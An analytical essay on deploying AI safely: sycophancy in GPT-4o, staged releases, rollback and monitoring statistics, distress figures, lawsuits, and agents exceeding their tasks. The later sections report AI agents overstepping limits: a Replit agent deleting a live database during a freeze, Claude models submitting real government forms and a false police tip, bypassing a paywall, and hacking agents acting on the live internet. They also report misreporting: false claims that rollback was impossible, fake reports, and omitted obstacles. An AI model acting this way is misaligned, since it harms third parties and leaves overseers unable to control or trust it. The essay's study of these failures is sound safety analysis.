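OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o altogether. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* relays Wall Street Journal reports that link long exchanges with the model to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. At least 13 lawsuits followed. The reports do not establish that the model caused these deaths, and they concern GPT-4o in general, not just the few days of the faulty update. Still, a rollback only restores the previous version, which may have similar faults.

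OpenAI says that GPT-5, the replacement, gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the *GPT-5 system card* documents a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. Some outside evidence supports the claim of improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

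Wider comparisons are less encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it. The upward trend since 2024 is only slight, small enough to be chance. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini, so the newest scored about the same as the oldest. By contrast, a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy had grown, even though almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared.

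These findings can all be true because the studies measure different things. A developer can train a model to stop giving the replies that caused a scandal, but the model may still side with users in everyday disputes. A study in *Science* in March 2026 compared 11 models with people responding to the same requests for advice. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that people endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time and that the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher.

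The results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models in their chat apps and through their programming interfaces (APIs). In one test, researchers give a model both sides' accounts of the same quarrel, and count it as sycophantic if it tells both people they are in the right. A developer or auditor who runs such a test only through the API could misjudge what ordinary users see.

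### Weighing a warning against good metrics

Before the April release, OpenAI had to compare a vague impression with several favourable numbers. A simple rule is to hold back a release if

*q* × *H* > *D*

where *q* is the probability that the release is bad, *H* is the harm a bad release would do before the developer reversed it, and *D* is the cost of delay.

Suppose that one update in 20 is bad, and that testers say "something feels off" about half of the bad updates and a tenth of the good ones. After such a warning, the probability that the update is bad is

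*q* = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.21

The update is still probably fine, but the developer should hold it back if a bad release would do more than about five times as much harm as a delay. That threshold is easily exceeded when the delay is a week of further testing and the product has hundreds of millions of users.

Favourable ratings from users should not cancel the warning if flattery itself raises ratings. The *Science* study included an experiment with 2,405 people. Lee reports that after one conversation with a flattering AI, participants felt surer that they were right and were less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. In an invented example, if users like 90% of flattering updates but only 60% of sound ones, a good A/B test result raises the probability that the update is bad from 21% to 28%. The same problem affects any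 metric that the suspected fault would improve.

The strongest objection is that testers can always find something to dislike. If they complained about half of the good updates as well as half of the bad ones, a warning would leave the probability of a bad update at 5%. A developer can check how well warnings predict problems by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. It can also ask a worried tester for examples and turn them into a test, which might have identified the sycophancy in GPT-4o within days.

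Someone also needs the authority to act on the answer. OpenAI's account does not name the person who decided to release the April update. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers give one clear owner responsibility for responding to dangerous models, and settle beforehand who can decide and what would trigger a decision. This advice is for models already in use, but it applies equally to launches.

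A bad release is also easier to stop if a launch needs explicit approval of the model's behaviour. The approver then has to explain why a tester's vague worry is unimportant, whereas if a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, the tester has to argue against a set of good results. OpenAI's new process requires such approval, which is an improvement, but the approver will be under pressure to say yes if they are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

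### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems, and then widens access. This reduces *H* in the rule above, so a developer with doubts can start with a few users instead of releasing to everyone or nobody.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a 1% release would have reached about 5 million people in a week. The faulty update was available to everyone for roughly four days. At 1%, it would have taken about 400 days to cause the same exposure. A week at 1% followed by a week at 10% would have caused as much exposure as 0.77 days of full release.

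The first stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. Let *N* be the number of conversations a day, *s* the share that get the new version, *p* its failure rate, and *d* the fraction of failures that the developer notices. After *T* days, the developer should have noticed about *sNpdT* failures. By the same calculation as for tests before release, a 95% chance of noticing at least one requires this number to reach 3, which takes

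*T* = 3 / (*sNpd*)

With 100 million conversations a day, as before, and a 1% release, the times are as follows.

| Failure rate | Failures a day | Time needed if the developer notices every failure | Time needed if it notices 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 3 days | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 30 days | about 8 years |

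Noticing failures is as important as limiting the size of the release. OpenAI had already tried the GPT-4o update on a small group, but the A/B test lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy. Extending the test would have helped little without a better measure of sycophancy.

One failure may also prove nothing, because the old version fails sometimes as well. The developer then has to show that the new version fails more often. With 99% of users still on the old version, it knows the old rate quite precisely, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small group. For an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has risen by a factor of *r*, at the usual 5% significance level, the small group must be large enough to produce about

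((1.96 + 0.84√*r*) / (*r* − 1))²

failures at the old rate. That is about 10 failures if the rate has doubled, but about 800 if it has risen by a tenth. At an old rate of 1 in 100,000, a 1% release would detect a doubling in a day and a 10% rise in 81 days, assuming that the developer notices every failure.

Some harms take time to appear. If a chatbot draws a person into a delusion over six weeks, a one-week release stage will end before the delusion develops, even with 5 million participants.

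It also matters which users get a model first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release that went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users. This gives early warning of problems in workplace use and at first keeps a powerful model away from most potential misusers. But such organisations are a poor sample of the people who confide in a chatbot, and volunteers for an early trial are probably unrepresentative too. To estimate how often a model will fail in general use, the developer needs a random sample of its users.

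### What a developer can restrict or withdraw

Rollback worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. Rollback cannot undo what a model has already done, such as deleting files or persuading someone to stop taking medication, and it does not help if the previous version has the same fault.

O'Brien and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list other "deployment corrections" that a developer can apply, alone or in combination. They focus on catastrophic risks, but the same tools work for smaller ones. They discuss drawbacks mainly for shutdown; the other drawbacks in the table follow from what each restriction takes away.

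| Correction | Examples | Cost to people who depend on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts; keep access only for approved ones | Innocent users lose access if the developer blocks too widely |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Work slows down, and heavy users may have to stop |
| Restrict functions | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can consider; reduce an agent's autonomy | Some tasks fail or need more human work, and filters block some harmless answers |
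| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications; stop the model from browsing or using other tools | Products built for those uses stop working |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut its power; destroy it; require independent review before it returns | Everything built on it breaks unless there is a substitute |

The right choice depends on the fault. A limit on prompts per hour reduces the damage from an agent that makes mistakes quickly, but does little to protect someone who has one harmful conversation a day. For sycophancy, changing the system prompt was a sensible first step because it took effect while the slower rollback was still under way.

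A model gets harder to shut down as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. In some industries, suddenly losing a model could cause deaths or large financial losses. A company may also delay withdrawing a model because it could lose customers to a less careful competitor.

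Preparation can reduce these problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with customers in advance which restrictions they may impose, and help them plan fallbacks such as a simpler model or human staff. In one of their imagined cases, a company limits prompts for everyone except emergency services and other customers it has already approved. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop too fast for people to meet and decide what to do, with people able to step in when a trigger fails to detect a problem.

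### Why open weights cannot be recalled

All these corrections depend on the developer controlling access to the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot shut the model down from a central server or make people delete their copies. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. A theft or leak of a closed model's weights has the same effect.

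A developer that finds a fault can still publish a corrected version and a clear warning. Many users will probably switch to the new version if it is better, though those who liked the fault will not. The developer can also ask websites to remove the old files, which slows new downloads, and ask companies that offer the model as a service to replace it. Others can strengthen their defences. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined cases, people use a leaked model to attack a different company's system, and that company trains its detection software against a copy of the leaked model.

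A developer has the best chance to stop a bad release before it publishes the model's weights. It can first offer the model as a hosted service for a trial period of some months and correct what goes wrong. Once the weights are published, people will still modify the model in ways that the trial did not cover.

Open weights also have an advantage, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps it when the developer withdraws that version, and the developer can't force a faulty update on it. For a model that could do only modest damage, this may be worth more than the ability to recall it. But *H* includes all the harm that happens before a reversal, and publishing weights can't be fully reversed, so the same doubt about a model should count more against publishing its weights than against launching it as a hosted service.

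### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

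OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often on hard tasks than its predecessor, an improvement customers would notice. But a model trained to keep going despite obstacles may also ignore limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user and used external tools when this was unsafe. As with GPT-4o, a quality that users value had improved while a less visible one got worse. This time OpenAI had tests for the less visible quality, and it paused the release because of the results.

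OpenAI did not go on to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. It published a safety card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new version of Astra than they would have under the October plan.

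According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The news reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports more honestly, or how much dishonesty OpenAI was prepared to accept.

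## What can monitoring find once people are using a system?

A staged release or a rollback helps only if the developer notices that something is wrong. Developers monitor systems in use by checking conversations, actions and errors for signs of trouble. Monitoring can reveal failures that tests did not cover. But when a problem is rare, most alerts are false alarms, and harm that happens offline may not show up in the chat.

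### What developers can monitor

The widest survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with officials, companies and researchers, and divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What it checks | One of the difficulties |
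|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job | Developers often have no correct answers to compare its output with |
| Operations | Whether the service keeps running normally | The logs sit on many separate machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Developers know little about who the users are or what they intend |
| Security | Whether attackers or misusers can exploit the system | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
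| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws and rules | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system does people good or harm more widely | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Some barriers affect every category. There are no agreed standards for what to measure, monitoring costs money, and people who understand it are hard to hire. Companies have little reason to publish what they find. A developer may also be unable to see a problem, because businesses that build products on its model don't have to share how customers use them. With open-weight models, there may be no central organisation to do the monitoring. Some workshop participants were also unsure what their organisation should do after monitoring finds something odd.

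These practitioner views, collected in 2025, show what people in the field worry about, not how common each problem is. Human factors covered the widest range of difficulties and made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area, which includes chatbots' effects on people in distress.

### How the main methods work

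An automated classifier is a program or model that separates messages showing a particular problem from those that don't. A developer typically sets one up like this:

1. Write a definition of the problem, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Have people label a set of conversations using that definition.
3. Train or instruct a model to score each new message.
4. Choose the score above which a message raises an alert.
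5. Decide what an alert does. It may only add to a count, or it may show the user a helpline number, move the conversation to a safer model or call in a human reviewer.

A classifier can scan every message, but it finds only what its definition covers. One designed to detect suicidal messages may miss a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

Clustering can reveal problems that nobody has defined in advance. The version that tries to protect privacy began with Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation without personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that are too small and arranges the rest from broad topics to narrow ones. An analyst reads the descriptions instead of the conversations. If many people began asking a chatbot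 how to stop taking a prescribed drug, the analyst could see that group grow without having searched for it.

Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare problems. Suppose the software analyses a million conversations and shows only groups of at least 1,000. A problem that occurs in 0.05% of conversations produces 500 cases, too few to appear even if they all fall into one group. Tamkin and colleagues call this the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in a passage that Rao and colleagues quote. They also warn that Clio can't determine what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

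Later studies have also published patterns instead of conversations. Rao and colleagues cite Chatterji and colleagues' study of how people use ChatGPT as another example.

User reports are cheaper and can cover what happened after the chat. But participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to answer. Some users may not know they can report a problem. Underreporting is particularly serious for sycophancy, because someone may be delighted with a chatbot that supports their delusion. A relative or doctor is more likely to see the harm but can't use the thumbs-down button in that person's chat.

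Finally, the developer can have people read a random sample of conversations. This can catch problems that a classifier misses, but reviewers have to read many messages to find rare ones. If a problem affects 0.05% of messages, a reviewer would find about five cases in a random sample of 10,000. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 770,000 messages. Developers can reduce the amount of reading by sampling more heavily from messages that a classifier has flagged, then adjusting the estimate for the uneven sample.

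### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose that 0.05% of messages show a problem, and a monitor catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million messages, the results would be:

| | Messages with the problem | Messages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 495 | 9,995 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,505 |

The share of alerts that are right is

(0.0005 × 0.99) / (0.0005 × 0.99 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 4.7%

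About 19 of every 20 alerts are therefore false, although the monitor classifies 99% of messages correctly. The base rate of the problem is so low that the 1% of problem-free messages flagged by mistake far outnumber all the real cases. Catching every real case would raise the share of correct alerts to only 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 33%.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates examines the 10,490 flagged messages, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, 590 alerts remain and 83% of them are correct. The second check also misses another five cases, bringing the total to ten out of 500, and adds the cost of running it.

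This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two monitors' errors are independent. If the first monitor wrongly flags a novelist's dialogue about suicide, the second may do the same. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first's false alarms, only 9% of the remaining alerts would be correct. It therefore makes sense for the second check to use different information, such as the whole conversation instead of one message.

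Human reviewers can understand context better, but they are expensive. With 100 million messages a day (again a round number) and two minutes for each alert, reviewing every alert from the first monitor would take about 35,000 hours a day, or about 4,400 people working eight-hour shifts. If a second check filtered the alerts first, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 250 people would be enough. They would still make mistakes, and a person in crisis might need help before a reviewer reached the alert.

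How accurate an alert has to be depends on what it triggers. An alert that is right one time in 20 can justify showing people a helpline number, because this does little harm to the 19 who don't need it, but it is far too inaccurate to justify sending the police to all 20 homes.

False flags also inflate counts. In the example, the monitor flags 1.05% of messages, 21 times the true rate. A developer can correct for this only if it knows the error rates very precisely. If it believed the false-flag rate was 0.98% when it was 1%, its corrected estimate of the problem would be 0.07% instead of 0.05%. Missed cases are even harder to measure. Only five of the 989,510 unflagged messages show the problem, so someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding one.

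### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed public figures on chatbot users in distress, covering three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Claimed fall in undesired answers in real use | Clinicians' estimate of the fall since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
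| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

Out of every 100 million weekly users, about 70,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people are counted in more than one row.

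To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a warning sign and what a good answer looks like, then estimated how often each occurred in real conversations. The company calls the results initial and says they may change substantially as its methods improve. It acknowledges the base-rate problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Its post doesn't give the detector's error rates. They must be much lower than in the example above, or OpenAI must have corrected for them, because a false-flag rate of 1% would by itself flag about 20 times as many messages as the 0.05% it reports.

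The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. With so many users, some would be in crisis in any week even if they had never opened the app, and unhappy people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot or who used one differently.

The claimed improvement compares an updated GPT-5 with the version OpenAI released on 15 August 2025. It's a relative figure, and the post doesn't give the share of bad answers in real use before or after the update. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 40% to 14%.

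OpenAI supports the claim with two kinds of test. Automated graders gave the new model 92% for its answers in difficult mental health conversations, up from 27%, and 91% in conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance were deliberately hard, so the scores are a poor guide to average conversations.

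In the other test, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones. They belonged to OpenAI's own network of clinicians, some of whom also wrote model answers for the company, although OpenAI calls them independent. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the experts' verdicts contain real information despite a lot of disagreement.

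The improvement is probably real, since the clinicians and the automated graders both found it in all three areas, but its size is less certain. Outside tests by the laboratory Transluce also point to better behaviour in a later model. But outsiders who send test prompts can see only how the model answers, not how many real users are in distress or what happened to them.

### What the lawsuits say about monitoring

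In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Part of their case is that OpenAI used technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

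OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine broke its terms of service, had suicidal thoughts years before he used the product and told the chatbot that people had ignored his requests for help. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The chat logs are sealed, so the public can't judge which side describes them fairly.

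The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. *Order Re* (2026), the court's ruling on a petition to coordinate the cases, lists it among them. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal, puts the number of coordinated suits at 33. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

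One of the newer cases concerns conversations after the October 2025 update. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that between January and April 2026 ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say that 23 days before he died, he asked the chatbot directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities.

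If the parents are right, a classifier could have detected the direct question. The gradual change over the preceding months would have been much harder to detect, because a message about Nietzsche or human flourishing looks harmless on its own. KQED reports that the father counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent in three sessions. A monitor could detect that pattern only by comparing many messages, and it would then have to distinguish the boy's conversations from those of students who write to ChatGPT about Greek ethics.

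Other plaintiffs argue that OpenAI did detect a danger and failed to act. Seven suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse the company of not telling the authorities about the shooter, although it had flagged her account for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

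Requiring companies to report every automatic alert could lead them to report far more innocent users than attackers, which is a good argument against it. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. Among 100 million users, it would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report only after a trained person has read the conversation and found a credible threat. That duty would affect far fewer innocent users, but the company would need enough reviewers to read the flagged conversations.

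### Harm outside the conversation

Monitoring can record what a user types and what the system answers, but not whether the user then takes the advice, quarrels with a spouse or stops going to work. The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, may be an example of this limit.

In January 2026, Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that a *New York Times* review of her chat history found at least 158 expressions of concern about the plan. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the older model involved was no longer available.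 No court has ruled on the allegations.

The conversation contained warnings, but a monitor for suicidal messages would probably have missed them because Wan was trying to keep her job prospects and did not want to die. OpenAI could not tell from the messages stopping that she had died, since they also stop when a user gets bored with the product or switches to a competitor.

The case also shows the limits of measuring only the newest model. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced its improvements to the default model and said it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Wan was still using GPT-4o, which remained in the consumer product until 13 February. Either the system did not treat her questions as sensitive, or it moved them to a safer model and that did not help.

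A developer needs information from outside the chat to learn about outcomes. It could make reporting easy for families and doctors, or ask volunteers about their health and relationships over several months. Counting messages can't replace these follow-up studies, although they are slow and the people in most trouble may drop out.

### Privacy and access for researchers

Monitoring for distress means examining the messages people would least want a stranger to read. If users expect someone to read their messages or call the police, some may stop confiding in a chatbot, including those who have nobody else to tell. Removing names is not enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user.

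Developers can make monitoring less intrusive. A classifier can run without anyone reading the conversation, and a reviewer may need to see only the part that caused the alert. Adult users could choose in advance a friend for the company to contact in an emergency. But these measures also make monitoring less complete. A short extract may lack the context that shows a message is fiction, and an isolated user may have no friend to name.

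Users' privacy choices also affect what developers learn. OpenAI was right to leave people who withhold their data out of its replay study, but the study could miss problems that affect them and not the people who share their data.

One reason to let outside researchers study usage data is to check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI decides what counts as a bad answer, builds the detector, chooses the judges and publishes the result. It may do all this honestly, but nobody else can tell whether the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning is 0.15%, half that or double. Researchers could also ask questions that a company has little reason to ask, such as whether people who become attached to a chatbot see less of their friends a year later.

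According to sources collected by Rao and colleagues, companies restrict access because of laws against sharing personal data without consent, privacy promises to business customers, trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. The first two are good reasons not to hand over conversations, but they don't justify withholding a detector's error rates, which contain no personal data.

The risk of lawsuits is real. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over product safety claims that they call unfounded. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private suits in the same week. A company in this position may fear that any figure it publishes will become evidence against it. But secrecy makes its safety claims harder to believe, and independent confirmation would defend it better than its own assurances.

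Researchers can make progress without a copy of everyone's conversations. They could send a company their own classifier, and the company could run it and return only the totals. Outside clinicians could label a random sample of conversations on the company's premises, under the same rules as its staff. People could donate their own chat histories, although donors are unlikely to be typical users. Researchers could also use public collections such as WildChat, though OpenAI's forecasts were less accurate with it.

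The most useful first step would be for companies to publish how many real cases their detectors catch and how many of their alerts are false, and for outsiders to check both figures on a sample. The check would need repeating regularly, because a new model, a new group of users or a modified detector can change the error rates.

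## How can AI agents be kept within the task they were given?

When a monitor flags a chatbot's bad answer, there may still be time to help the user before they act on it. But an agent that deletes a database or submits a form may do the damage before anyone reads the alert. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Agents take many actions in each task, which gives them more chances to go wrong. A mistake may also affect people who never agreed to use the system, such as a police force that receives an agent's false tip.

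Developers can instruct an agent to stay within its task and train it to follow such instructions. They can also build limits into the software around the agent so that it cannot take certain actions. Cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that instructions and training are too unreliable to use alone.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

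The agent then wrote that it had acted without permission and, as Tom's Hardware reports, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he got his data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent could have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with fake data and reports, according to NDTV.

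Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. He also announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically separate the database used for development from the live one.
- It would improve its rollback system.
- It would add a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

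Separating the databases addresses the main cause, which was that an agent doing development work could delete live data. With a planning-only mode, the software would also have enforced Lemkin's freeze. Masad announced the changes within days of the deletion, too early for anyone to know how well they worked.

### Anthropic's agents on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed a series of cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Anthropic found most of them by reviewing records of past tests, and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

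In one test, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice version of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real government website and submitted the form there. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form that Anthropic had told it to complete but not submit, mistakenly believing that a confirmation page would follow.

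Anthropic did not name the agencies, but the State Department said the company's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. In *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, Cross (2026) links these applications to the failed practice forms.

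Reports disagree about when most of the applications arrived. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. The date for most of them is August 2026 in Cross and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). PJ Media is an opinion site, but it gives a source for its date, which makes 2025 somewhat more likely. The year matters because Anthropic had already disclosed by August 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, so applications in that month would suggest that it was slow to restrict web access.

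In a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police site. The model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for information about the murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and gave no name or contact details. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

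Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This explains the practice forms but not the tip, because nothing had blocked the model in that case. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the tip and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but the tip would still have given a detective who received it a false lead.

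Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also stopped internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work, ITmedia reports.

One of the disclosed cases occurred during ordinary work rather than a test. Anthropic staff were using Claude to gather public data for a statistics project, and the model obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* quotes the company as saying that nobody had asked the model to do this, that it did not touch any voting records, and that Anthropic now blocks such actions.

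### Why instructions fail

These cases show that an instruction can fail in several ways. The person writing it may not think of everything, as with the police tip. The agent may misjudge what an action does, as Haiku 4.5 did when it expected another confirmation page. And sometimes the agent does what the instruction forbids, as Replit's agent did during the freeze.

An instruction can also contain a false statement. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the company had told the models that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic's later assessment found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it showed what the company calls recklessness,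 a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. One of the models stopped when it realised that its target was real, but the others show why a developer should disconnect the network and check that it is disconnected, not just tell the model that it is offline.

Training can make agents more likely to respect limits, but the improvement may not carry over to the next version. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target in OpenAI's tests, but its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeded its permissions. A customer who relied on the first version's behaviour could therefore have had an agent that exceeded its permissions after an update.

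### The UK test of July 2026

Most reports of agents exceeding their task do not give the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is an exception. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's totals imply this split:

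| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

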